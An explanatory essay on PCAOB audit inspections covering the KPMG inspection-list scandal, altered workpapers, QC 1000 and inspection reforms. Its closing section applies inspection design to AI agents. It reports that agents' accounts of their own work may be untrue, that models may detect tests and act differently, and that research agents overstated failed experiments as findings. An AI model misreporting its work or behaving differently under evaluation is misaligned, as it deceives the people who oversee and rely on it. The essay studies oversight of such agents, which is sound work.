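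Being inspected is worth more to an auditor abroad than to one in the US, because it sets the auditor apart from local competitors that the PCAOB doesn't inspect. The PCAOB inspects all of the Big Four, so an American company choosing among them would have to compare their inspection results, and the differences are often small enough that they could be due to chance. Clients can therefore value inspection while mostly ignoring the reports.

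### Better evidence or a thicker file

An auditor who works more hours after a finding may not be gathering more evidence. Suppose an inspector criticises an auditor for accepting a bank's forecast of how many borrowers will fail to repay. The next year, the auditor could compare the bank's past forecasts with its actual losses and look for independent data on local property prices. Or she could do the same work as before and add six pages explaining why she found the forecast reasonable. Either approach would take more hours and might improve her chance of passing an inspection, but only the first could reveal that the forecast is too optimistic.

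Documentation has some value of its own. An auditor who has to write down why she believes a forecast may notice that her reasons are poor, and her reviewer can challenge them. Documentation becomes defensive when she has already made up her mind and is writing only to satisfy an inspector.

The best evidence on how inspection changes auditors' work comes from large firms' internal inspections, which auditors can often anticipate and prepare for. In an early version of *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi concluded that under weak inspection programmes auditors' extra effort "likely involves excessive documentation".

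In the later version, Aobdia and Petacchi report some improvement in companies' accounts in the year of the internal inspection, so at least part of the extra effort was useful. Teams that got a good rating went back to their old level of effort, much as auditors eased off after a clean PCAOB inspection. Teams that got a bad rating kept working harder on that client, apparently even if the PCAOB had judged their firm's internal inspection programme deficient. But the extra work improved the client's accounts only at firms whose programmes had not been judged deficient.

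The same distinction helps in weighing the studies of PCAOB inspections. The extra audit hours Aobdia found could include a lot of defensive documentation. DeFond and Lennox's result is harder to explain that way, because auditors can't discover that a company's controls are failing by describing the same tests in more detail.

Glover and colleagues found that auditors disagree with inspectors about what counts as enough evidence, and an auditor who thinks a criticism is wrong may well respond with paperwork. But inspections can also help auditors deal with clients. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) points out that an auditor under pressure to accept an aggressive figure can tell the client that the PCAOB may examine it.

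### How KPMG got the inspection lists

In September 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected the previous year were deficient. That was 46%, up from 34%. The SEC's accounting office was highly critical, and KPMG made better inspection results a priority.

KPMG's plan included hiring Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes in detail what followed. KPMG admitted the facts in it, although the findings do not bind the individuals.

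On his last day at the PCAOB, in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review that year, the focus areas for each, and the PCAOB's criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, he had lunch with several senior partners, including David Middendorf, who ran the national office responsible for audit quality. Sweet testified that Middendorf asked him whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank, and told him the next day to remember where his pay came from.

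Within days Sweet gave the full list to his supervisor, Thomas Whittle, who forwarded it to Middendorf with the comment "We will not be broadcasting this." By then the PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of the audits on the list.

The 2015 list arrived too late for anyone to change much, because KPMG had already locked all but two of the audit files. Whittle instead had Sweet tell some of the partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so that they could prepare for the inspectors' questions. KPMG's training materials stressed giving inspectors the "best first answer". The firm also had a consultant building a model to predict the next year's selections, and Sweet supplied the PCAOB's confidential criteria to help.

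KPMG also used the information to seek new business. When a partner was preparing a pitch to a Spanish bank, Sweet sent him confidential comment forms describing how another firm had failed to test loan losses properly in its audit of a different Spanish bank.

### Seven banks and a cover story

Sweet helped bring a friend, Cynthia Holder, from the PCAOB to KPMG in August 2015. Holder's friend Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader, was still at the PCAOB. In March 2016 Wada reacted angrily when he learned that the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion. On 28 March he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect.

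This time KPMG had signed its audit reports but had not yet locked the files. The senior partners saw that they could use the rest of the 45 days then allowed for assembling the files, and they chose seven banks from the list for further review. All seven were already in a programme KPMG had set up to improve its audits of loan-loss allowances, the amounts banks set aside for loans they don't expect to recover in full. Inspectors had repeatedly criticised these audits.

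Reviewing only those seven audits would have looked suspicious, so David Britt, a partner who specialised in banking, told the partners on all 35 bank audits in the programme that the national office needed more information to finish its routine reporting. Over the next few weeks, Sweet, Holder and others in the national office reviewed the seven files and proposed changes. The engagement teams decided which changes to make. Because of the cover story, people could help revise a file without knowing the real reason for the request.

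In its 2016 inspection, the PCAOB made no comments on KPMG's audits of the general loan-loss allowance. It named the audits of two banks whose files Sweet had reviewed as "positive quality events", audits so good that it wanted to find out what had made them successful. According to the SEC, Whittle worried that deficiencies would be hard to explain if they came back in a year when the firm had no list.

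After KPMG reported the scheme, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks to replace the ones KPMG had known about. Six of them had deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances.

If advance notice had made no difference, and six deficient audits had been spread at random among those ten banks and the seven that KPMG had reviewed, all six would be among the ten replacements about one time in 60. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors knew about the cheating by the time they reviewed the replacement banks and may have been stricter, and because the two results may not cover exactly the same parts of the allowance. Still, there are few chances to compare a firm's results with and without advance notice, and the difference here is very large.

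### Discovery and punishment

Wada passed on more information in early 2017, including a list of 47 companies, the focus areas for the banks and a PCAOB list of KPMG partners with poor performance evaluations. The information was valuable mostly because auditors were still working on these audits. According to the SEC, when Sweet asked what they should do with the list, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use".

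Sweet began warning partners. One of them suspected that KPMG had obtained confidential information, and her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. The inspectors had not discovered this themselves, and they had praised some of the revised files. If that partner had kept quiet, KPMG's 2016 results would probably have been publicly recorded as a striking improvement.

In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). People at KPMG had gamed two checks on their competence, using PCAOB data illicitly to game the regulator's inspections and cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Auditors shared exam answers, and some found they could lower the pass mark by changing a number in the exam's web link.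 A few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

Four of the six people charged in the criminal case pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed.

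Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the question on appeal was whether a list of planned inspections is property. The trial judge thought it was, because the PCAOB had spent time and money creating it. Later rulings in other cases took a narrower view of property. In a July 2023 *Motion Information Statement* to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, prosecutors conceded that the lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". They asked the court to send the case back so they could drop the charges.

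The court agreed that December, and judges then threw out the other convictions, the last of them Holder's in March 2024. She had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). The US had already deported Britt to Australia. Middendorf's lawyer said his client had never committed a crime.

Some penalties remained despite the reversals. The SEC barred people involved from practising before it, most of the six lost or gave up their accounting licences, and KPMG's former head of audit paid $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme. But the SEC had to drop its remaining cases against Middendorf and Wada in 2023, after its enforcement staff gained access to files meant for the officials judging such cases. Someone considering leaking an inspection list today has less reason to fear a wire fraud conviction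 than Wada did in 2016.

KPMG now locks electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing an audit report, and it has moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice. The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an internal tip line.

### Changing the clock

Once the PCAOB announces an inspection, a firm can alter workpapers that it should already have locked. The PCAOB found that staff at Raines & Fischer, a New York firm, did this before inspections in 2020 and 2022. They created and changed numerous workpapers, and set back the clocks on their computers so that the new documents would seem old. They also printed documents to PDF, which can hide a file's editing history. Two partners then met the inspectors and didn't tell them about any of this.

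These were audits of brokers and dealers, so they would not have affected the deficiency rates for public companies. In December 2024 the PCAOB revoked the firm's registration, barred three partners and imposed fines totalling $465,000. The firm and the partners neither admitted nor denied the findings.

This also happens in audits of public companies. In February 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned an audit partner named Maughan, who had given inspectors altered workpapers for five such audits in 2020 and 2023. He later gave investigators the same altered files, along with altered documents from three more audits.

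Large firms have altered audit documents too. Deloitte's Brazilian firm paid $8 million in 2016, then the PCAOB's largest penalty, over false audit reports and a cover-up that included altered documents and false testimony. The PCAOB also announced sanctions against 12 of the firm's former partners and staff (PCAOB, 2016). The firm's own investigation found 56 altered workpapers from one year's audit of the company Gol and 14 from reviews of its quarterly accounts, according to Going Concern's *Deloitte's Brazil Firm Covered Up a Couple of Bad Audits*.

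Nobody knows how common this is, because successful alterations leave no trace in the statistics. They simply count as audits without a deficiency.

### When the rate measures ordinary work

KPMG's three lists reached it at different stages of the audit, and the stage determined what the firm could do.

| Inspection year | State of the audits when the list arrived | How people at KPMG used it |
|---|---|---|
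| 2015 | Signed, with nearly all files locked | Prepared partners for inspectors' questions |
| 2016 | Signed, with files still open | Reviewed and revised workpapers |
| 2017 | Mostly still in progress | Warned partners and assigned extra help to two audits |

The 2017 list could have led to better audits. Extra specialists on a bank audit may find a real error before the auditor signs, which would benefit the bank's investors. But the inspection result would still have been misleading, because the firm's other clients would not have had the same help. A deficiency rate describes a firm's ordinary work only if the firm treats inspected audits like all the others. This requires that the firm not know which files inspectors will open while it can still improve the work, and that it be unable to change the files afterwards.

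A firm that learns in advance which audits will be inspected can look much better by fixing even a few of them. At KPMG's 46% deficiency rate, inspectors who reviewed 50 audits would expect to find 23 deficient. If the firm had secretly fixed 13 of the 50, they would expect about 17, or 34%. The firm would seem to have returned to its rate from the year before the deterioration, even though none of the other audits had improved. Random selection would not prevent this, because the list could still leak once the audits had been chosen.

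The PCAOB's new 14-day limit on assembling files would have made the 2016 scheme much harder. Most large American companies with calendar financial years publish their audited accounts by mid-March, so KPMG would probably have had to lock most of the seven files before Wada made his call. The limit is less effective against people who are willing to change a computer's clock.

The PCAOB could deal with that by making firms send it a digital fingerprint of every file on the day they lock it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing a single word produces a different code. The PCAOB wouldn't have to store or read the files, and clients' information would stay private. When inspectors later opened a file, they could recompute the code to see whether anyone had altered it. Firms would still need a way to add documents openly, as the present rules allow. The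 fingerprint also wouldn't help inspectors detect a file that was false from the start, like the old workpapers that Borgers's staff copied and redated.

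## Inspecting a firm's quality control system instead of single audits

People at KPMG wanted the PCAOB's inspection lists because the firm's results depended on a few dozen audit files. The PCAOB now plans to rely less on individual files and concentrate on each firm's quality control system, which it has always inspected as well.

### What inspectors examine in the firm itself

The standard in force until December 2026 covers five subjects: auditors' independence and integrity, staff management, the choice of clients, how teams carry out audits, and the firm's monitoring of its own work. Staff management includes hiring and training. Carrying out an audit includes supervision and consultation, in which a team takes a difficult question to the firm's experts.

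Inspectors interview the firm's leaders and may read a sample of partners' personnel files, according to the PCAOB's 2026 procedures. They want to know whether the firm rewards partners for good audits or mainly for bringing in business. They may also check whether the firm assessed a new client's risks before accepting it, and whether the audit team planned its work around those risks. When a foreign affiliate has audited part of an American client, they may look at how the US team supervised that work. They also examine the firm's internal inspections and how the firm responded to any problems found.

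### When several bad audits have one cause

Inspectors also treat deficient audits as possible signs of a fault in the firm. They consider the type, severity and frequency of the deficiencies, then look for a possible cause in the firm's methods and guidance.

In an invented example, inspectors review ten audits and find that three teams relied on a company's report without testing its accuracy. If each team independently had a 3% chance of making this mistake, three or more of the ten would make it in about one in 360 such reviews. But if the firm's standard checklist left out the test, and each team had a 30% chance of not noticing, three or more would make the mistake in about 62% of reviews. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to read the checklist. They would have much less reason if only one team had made the mistake, because even with a 3% chance per team, at least one of the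 ten teams would make it in about a quarter of reviews.

Inspectors look for many kinds of mistake, so a few will appear in more than one of a firm's audits by chance. To trace a repeated mistake to the firm's quality control system, inspectors still need to find its cause, such as a test missing from the firm's checklist or audit teams who say nobody taught them to do it. The PCAOB warns readers not to assume that a firm with several Part I.A deficiencies also has a criticism of its quality control in Part II.

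The board's staff have proposed making this judgement more uniform by grading each fault on its impact and on how likely it is to affect other audits. A fault with high impact but low likelihood would rank as moderate and count as a deficiency, while one with moderate impact and low likelihood would not.

### Twelve months to fix the problem

A firm has 12 months from the date of its inspection report to satisfy the board on the criticisms in Part II before they become public. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB published more of two earlier reports because, in each case, the firm had not dealt with certain quality control problems in time (PCAOB, 2026). It had done the same with one report in March (PCAOB, 2026). The board calls these "expanded reports". It made its criticisms of B F Borgers's quality control public in the same way.

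Under this arrangement, a firm can avoid embarrassment by fixing the fault, which is what the PCAOB wants. But it works best if firms fear publication, and the research found little sign that American clients leave an auditor over a bad inspection report.

The bargain also leaves investors waiting a long time. In a PCAOB staff example, inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts in the middle of 2025, and the report is dated 31 March 2026. The firm then has until 31 March 2027 to fix any faults in its system. After that deadline, the board has taken between four months and three years to decide whether the firm has done enough. If it took three years, investors would learn in 2030 about a weakness that inspectors found in 2025. The staff now suggest a target of four to nine months for this decision.

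A reader who sees no criticism of a firm's quality control can't tell whether inspectors found nothing, the firm fixed everything, or the board has yet to decide. Firms have also asked what "to the satisfaction of the Board" means. The staff's answer would include case studies and informal feedback during the 12 months, so that a firm can learn before the end if it has fixed the wrong thing.

### QC 1000

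The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, replaces rules that the AICPA wrote almost 30 years ago. It requires a firm to identify what could make its audits go wrong and to design a response to each risk. For example, a fast-growing firm might see a risk that its partners will take on too many clients. It could limit each partner's workload, then check whether partners keep to the limit. When the SEC approved the standard in September 2024, it explained that a firm must evaluate its whole system every year and report the result to the PCAOB, and that key people at the firm must certify the report.

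QC 1000 was due to take effect on 15 December 2025, but that August the board postponed it by 12 months. Investor groups generally accepted the delay but warned the board not to use it to rewrite or withdraw the standard. Audit firms wanted changes, and according to the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), they objected to the cost of QC 1000's more detailed rules and to its differences from the international standard, ISQM 1.

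The board proposed amendments on 9 June 2026. It adopted them on 9 September (PCAOB, 2026), and the SEC approved them on 2 November, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The standard and its amendments take effect on 15 December 2026.

Some of the amendments are administrative. Firms can keep their quality control records for five years instead of seven, and they can choose the date of their annual evaluation instead of using 30 September. The date affects how soon inspectors can use a firm's report. In the staff's example, a firm that evaluates its system as of 31 March reports by the end of May, in time for that year's inspection. A firm that keeps the September date reports in late November, so inspectors can't use its report until the following year.

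More importantly, the amendments remove the original standard's requirement that firms with more than 100 issuer clients appoint at least one person who could exercise independent judgement about the quality control system. Because firms evaluate their own systems each year, it would have been useful to have someone who could challenge the evaluation.

Under the other change, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to look for similar deficiencies in other audits only if the problem led, or could lead, to a conclusion that was wrong or lacked enough evidence. This spares firms from searching hundreds of files for a trivial lapse. But several small lapses can be an early sign of poor training, and a firm that doesn't look for them may not notice the poor training until an audit fails.

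### Fewer full reviews, but perhaps more files

The SEC's November decision covered the standard, not a new way of inspecting firms. In his June statement on the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, Logothetis said he hoped to pilot inspections focused on QC 1000 in 2027 and introduce them fully in 2028. The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), published in July, would make quality control systems the focus of inspections and use reviews of individual audits to "supplement and reinforce" that work. The PCAOB said its board intended to adopt the final plan later in the year, along with its 2027 budget.

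The Inspections Modernization Council advises on the details. The PCAOB announced its 12 members, all from outside the board, in July, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Here’s Who’s Serving on the PCAOB’s Inspections Modernization Council* (2026). The most specific version of the plan is in slides that staff prepared for the council's summer meetings. The PCAOB (2026) posted them in August with a warning that the board had not approved their contents.

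The staff would first assess how risky each firm is. For firms inspected every year, the assessment would affect both parts of the inspection.

| | Firm with lower risks | Firm with higher risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the system | A smaller sample of key controls, with some reliance on the firm's own tests | A larger sample and more controls, with no reliance on the firm's own tests |
| Traditional reviews of randomly chosen audits | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
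| Further audits chosen by risk | Some | Some |
| Audits opened to test a key control | A smaller sample | A larger sample |

The plan could be consistent with Logothetis's remark in April that the PCAOB might inspect more audits, because inspectors could review fewer audits in the traditional way and still open more files. At a Big Four firm, for example, they might fully review 25 random audits and 10 risky ones, then open 50 others just to check that the engagement quality reviewer was qualified. They would open 85 files, compared with 64 in 2025, but fully review only 35. Logothetis said much the same in June, when he told a conference that inspectors might "touch more files" in some cases.

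The random reviews could be a real improvement. At the 2025 pace of 12 a year, it would take more than 11 years to estimate one Big Four firm's deficiency rate reasonably precisely. At 25 a year it would take less than six years, and at 60 a little over two. But the staff also asked the council whether to choose audits mainly at random or mainly by risk, so these numbers could easily change.

### Does a better system mean better audits?

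The case for inspecting systems is strongest when many audits fail for the same reason. Suppose a faulty checklist has caused deficiencies in 40 of a firm's 700 audits. Inspectors who review 64 of the 700 at random would expect to find about four of the deficient audits. If the firm does the missing work on those four and changes nothing else, 36 deficient audits remain, and the checklist will cause more the next year. Correcting the checklist should prevent most such failures.

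In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis said that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements." He complained that the PCAOB now infers a firm's quality control from a non-statistical sample of its audits and does relatively little direct testing of the system. One of his examples was Marcum, where regulators alleged that rapid growth had outpaced its capacity and led to poor supervision and documentation in its audits.

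His example of Adelphia, a company involved in an early-2000s scandal, supports his case less well. Adelphia's auditor had correctly flagged the audit as risky and assigned a special reviewer, but according to the SEC's allegations the review did not effectively control the outcome. An inspector who read the firm's policies and checked whether it had followed them would have found a sensible procedure and an assigned reviewer. The inspector would have had to examine the audit itself to learn whether the review had worked.

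The PCAOB learned the same lesson from its first inspections of the Big Four, and Borgers also had quality reviews on paper. Logothetis accepts part of this point, since he wants to keep a baseline of traditional reviews and to see how systems operate in practice. The question is how many reviews that takes, and the staff have asked the council whether there should be a minimum.

System inspections may also find less at the firms that have improved most, because their remaining deficiencies tend to be isolated. If only one tired team at a firm makes a particular mistake, there may be no faulty checklist to correct.

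Inspecting individual audits also deters careless work. Botic said at a 2026 conference that audits improve when teams know that inspectors might review them, according to Vedder's *Highlights from American Law Institute’s Accountants’ Liability Conference 2026* (2026). A group of audit committee members who advise the Center for Audit Quality (2026) support a greater focus on quality control, partly because it would reduce unnecessary pressure on audit teams. Some of that pressure probably produces pointless paperwork, but some of it makes auditors careful.

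A more serious objection is that the public might learn less. The statutory confidentiality rule for quality control criticisms doesn't cover deficiencies in individual audits, so if inspectors spend more time on systems and less on audit files, more of what they find could stay private. Logothetis says he doesn't intend to make reports less transparent, but neither he nor the board can change the statute. On CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kramer calls the present reports an "irreplaceable measuring stick" and worries that diluting them would reduce the pressure on firms to improve.

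The PCAOB has to choose between reviewing audit files and testing firms' quality control systems partly because inspectors' time is expensive, and budget cuts have made the choice harder. In June 2026 the staff planned to start using AI assistants for work such as comment forms. In the long term, they also want AI to do a first review of focus areas and quality control, with a person following up. If that proved reliable, inspectors could test a firm's system without giving up so many full reviews.

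### The end of the deficiency-rate series

The staff's plan would also end the series of Part I.A deficiency rates, because their illustrative inspection report has no Part I.A. Each finding would instead get one of three grades, similar to those the UK regulator gives to audits.

| Proposed grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Audit failure / not independent | The firm lacked enough evidence for an opinion and should do more work, or it may not be independent of its client |
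| Improvement required | There was a significant deficiency or breach, but the opinion needs no further audit work |
| No / limited improvement required | Inspectors found no problem, or only an insignificant one |

Some findings now reported in Part I.A would count as audit failures. Others would get the middle grade because the rest of the evidence made a material misstatement unlikely. The middle grade would also include some significant findings that the PCAOB doesn't publish today.

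Suppose inspectors put 10 of a firm's 64 audits in Part I.A under the present system, a rate of 16%. If four of those moved to the middle grade, the failure rate would fall to 9% with no change in the audits or the inspectors. If six other audits also entered the middle grade because of findings that are now unpublished, and readers counted both grades as deficient, the rate would be 25%. Choosing more audits at random would probably lower either figure, as would counting files that inspectors opened only to test a single control.

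The new system could make it harder to tell whether the Big Four's audits really improved in 2025. The obvious test is to track their deficiency rate over the next few years, but if the system arrives in 2028, only the 2026 and 2027 inspections are likely to be comparable, and the pilot could affect those in 2027.

The PCAOB could preserve the comparison by publishing, for a few more years, how many fully reviewed audits would have gone into Part I.A. It would need to report the results for random and risk-based selections separately. Its staff have already listed the number of audits chosen by each method as a possible addition to the new reports.

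## Applying the inspection design to work done by AI agents

PCAOB staff want AI to help them inspect audits, and audit firms already use it to perform audits. In November 2026 KPMG (2026) announced the US launch of a system that uses AI *agents* in its auditors' everyday work. An agent is a program built on an AI model that can carry out a task with several steps, such as collecting documents, comparing them and drafting a conclusion. KPMG's agents draft risk assessments, help to test controls and check all the transactions in some parts of the accounts for unusual items. Auditors then review the results. During 2026 the firm rolled the system out to more than 125 American audit teams and 500 worldwide. KPMG aims to use the system in all its US private company audits in 2027 and plans to introduce it in phases for public companies.

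KPMG's British firm has used 100 AI agents on the audit of a FTSE 250 company. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Grant Thornton* (2026), a Greek article that draws on *Financial Times* interviews, reports that the agents worked alongside human auditors and, by KPMG's account, sometimes asked better questions. A person had to step in when one agent failed to match regulatory requirements to the company's documents.

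Somebody caught the mistake in that case, but Grant Thornton's British head of digital technology worries about mistakes that go unnoticed, and compares the danger to people's misplaced trust in partly self-driving cars. If an agent does nearly all of a job and an auditor checks only the end of it, the auditor may be unable to spot a basic mistake made at the start.

Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, now works at Oath CPAs, an AI-based audit firm that charges 25% less than traditional firms. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she said Oath wants "machine checking machine", with a human accountable for the opinion. She worries most about AI hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and automation bias (accepting a computer's output too readily).

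Inspectors depend on workpapers. An auditor used to need hours to write six pages defending a bank's loan forecast, but an agent can write them in seconds, so a long, polished file is now even weaker evidence that anyone thought hard about the forecast.

### What the PCAOB requires when auditors use AI

The PCAOB has no auditing standard written for AI, so the ordinary rules apply. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit, and the partner can't pass that responsibility to a program. Supervisors have to check that the team did the work and documented it, and that the results support the conclusions.

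Two amended standards deal with technology more directly, and both fully apply to audits of calendar-year 2026 accounts, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society. AS 1105 requires auditors to evaluate whether information they obtain or process with technology is relevant and reliable. AS 2301 covers what they do with the output. Suppose a tool examines 200,000 payments and flags 70 as unusual. The auditor has to investigate the 70 and decide whether, individually or together, they point to a misstatement or a weak control. The auditor also has to check the list of payments, for the same reason that Deloitte needed to check Issuer B's discount report. Even a tool that makes no errors will miss payments that aren't on the list.

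The amendments cover technology-assisted analysis in general but not how a firm should choose or test an AI model. The PCAOB has not formally confirmed the firms' view that the existing standards allow them to use AI models.

The documentation rules are easier to apply, because an outsider must be able to understand the file whatever tools the auditor used. CalCPA points out that under the similar rule for private company audits, a note that an "AI tool was used" is not enough. It also claims that PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms for using AI to find unusual accounting entries without recording how they set up the tool, what data it used or how they handled false alarms. That would be a normal Part I.A argument about missing evidence, but CalCPA doesn't identify any inspection report, so it is hard to know how common these findings are.

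Some people at the PCAOB have the opposite worry, that inspections could discourage firms from using automated tools. *Leading with clarity* (2025), a PCAOB speech to an advisory group, warned that unclear rules could drive firms back to less effective manual methods that feel safer in an inspection. CalCPA reports a board member's concern that inspectors might want firms to "turn over every rock" when documenting a model, which could make AI harder to defend than a traditional sample.

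The board mostly asked questions about AI in 2026. Botic invited comments on whether auditing standards need updating for it, according to Mondaq. A few months earlier, he had warned that growing dependence on AI could erode auditors' scepticism and judgement, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE*. Logothetis is setting up a process for firms to consult the PCAOB's chief auditor on novel questions. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that he believes AI can do only part of an auditor's job but will make accounting stronger.

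The international standard-setter has gone a little further. In November it published the first of four non-binding guides to managing the quality of AI audit tools, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The later guides will cover a firm's checks before it deploys a tool, auditors' use of the tool on a particular audit, and monitoring afterwards.

### A register of every task

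People who give work to an AI agent, like investors who rely on an audit, receive a finished result and often can't tell whether the work behind it was done well. Someone independent could inspect a sample of the agent's work, much as the PCAOB inspects completed audits.

The sample has to come from a complete list. The PCAOB more or less has one, because public companies file their audit reports with the SEC. Nobody keeps such a list of agents' work, and bad results can easily disappear. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests where developers submit AI-written papers to scientific conferences. A developer can submit many papers, announce the accepted ones and never mention the others.

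In a hypothetical example, agents complete 1,000 tasks for a company and get 200 wrong. Employees notice 150 of the bad results and delete them. An inspector who samples the remaining 850 would expect to find about 6% wrong, although the agents failed 20% of the time. Both figures are useful, since the 20% describes the agents' performance and the 6% describes the work the company used.

To apply the inspection design to AI agents, a company would have to register each task when an employee assigns it, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The entry should include the instructions, the model version, and the tools and data the agent could use, with what happened to the result added later. Because agents often split a job among several other agents, the company would also need a rule for counting tasks. It makes sense to count each job a person asks for as one task, however many agents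 work on it.

### Random samples and difficult cases

Inspectors could choose some tasks at random and others by risk, such as those in which an agent could make payments or change medical records. As with audits, they should report the two groups separately or weight them by size. Random selection would be much more practical than in auditing, because a busy company's agents might finish hundreds of tasks in an afternoon.

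Readers can misread an audit's results if they ignore how someone chose the cases, as an audit of SWE-bench Verified shows. This well-known AI test consists of 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, an AI model has to fix a fault in a program, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the problems the company audited had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

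However, OpenAI audited only 138 problems, which it picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The 59.4% comes to 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If 5% of the other 362 were also flawed, the true share would be 20%. OpenAI had good reason to start with the problems that models failed, but its audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark is broken.

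The choice of problems also affected which flaws OpenAI could find. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. These flaws make models fail, so problems with them were likely to be among the 138. Problems whose tests accept bad code were probably left out, because o3 would have passed them consistently.

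### Sealing the record before anyone chooses

To prevent revisions like those at KPMG, a system outside the agent's control could seal the record of each task with a digital fingerprint as soon as the task ended. Inspectors would draw their sample only after the records were sealed.

The sealed record should include copies of whatever the agent read. Suppose an agent reports that a supplier's website listed a price of $40, and an inspector finds $55 there three months later. Without a copy of the page, she can't tell whether the agent misread it or the supplier raised the price.

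The record of an agent's work should also separate what the agent did from what it wrote about itself. The system can record that an agent opened 400 files, but the agent's statement that it "carefully reviewed all the documents" is only more text from the model and may be untrue. The agent's account of why it reached a conclusion may also be wrong, even if it sounds sensible. Inspectors could give such statements no more weight than the PCAOB gives an auditor's oral explanation.

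Choosing tasks after the work is finished also makes it less likely that an AI model will detect a test and behave differently. Auditors similarly work harder on a file that they expect a colleague to review. Kirgis and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the results. They think that hiding a test from capable models is becoming infeasible. An inspector who samples ordinary finished work has much less to hide, because nobody had chosen the task when the agent did it. The agent might still work more carefully on everything because any task could be inspected, but that would be a benefit.

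### The original authors as inspectors

The reviewer should be independent of the developer, which wants to sell the agent, and of the user, who may have to explain why a bad result went to a customer. The reviewer also has to know the subject. Independence and expertise can conflict, as they did when outside inspectors replaced peer review in auditing.

Kirgis and colleagues chose graders for their expertise. They found two AI research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet published. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. The team gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. People who had written the original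 papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had proposed ideas much like the authors' early ones. But they gave up on their best ideas after small, weak tests, and then presented the failures as important findings. In one paper, an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "huge leap". A PCAOB inspector would recognise the problem, since the conclusion went well beyond the evidence.

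Both agents spent less than half of their budget for using the model, so they had not run out of money. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got similar results.

Two papers are far too few to give a failure rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to a question they had spent months on. The researchers acknowledge both problems and have published the reviews and most of the other material so that other experts can judge. The study does show that experts can find serious faults in research whose engineering all works.

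The study also tested AI reviewers. The agents had to send their drafts to another AI agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The agent reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. In the terms used for PCAOB inspectors, the study gives some evidence of the AI reviewer's sensitivity but none of its specificity. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

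Human reviewers aren't fully consistent. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.33, or a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Inspectors of agents' work could measure their own reviewers' consistency by giving some tasks to two reviewers.

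### Two verdicts on each task

Unlike a PCAOB inspector, someone who inspects agents' work could often tell whether the result was right as well as whether the evidence supported it. She should report the two verdicts separately.

Suppose a property company asks an agent which of its 600 leases let the tenant leave before 2028. The agent names 14. An inspector who reads the leases and the agent's log could find any of these:

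| | The evidence supported the answer | The evidence did not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer was right** | The agent read every lease and found all 14 | The agent read only 400 leases, but the other 200 happened to contain no such clause |
| **The answer was wrong** | The agent read every lease, but someone had filed a false copy of one | The agent read only 400 leases and missed three clauses in the rest |

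An inspector who checked only the answer would pass the agent that skipped 200 leases and was lucky.

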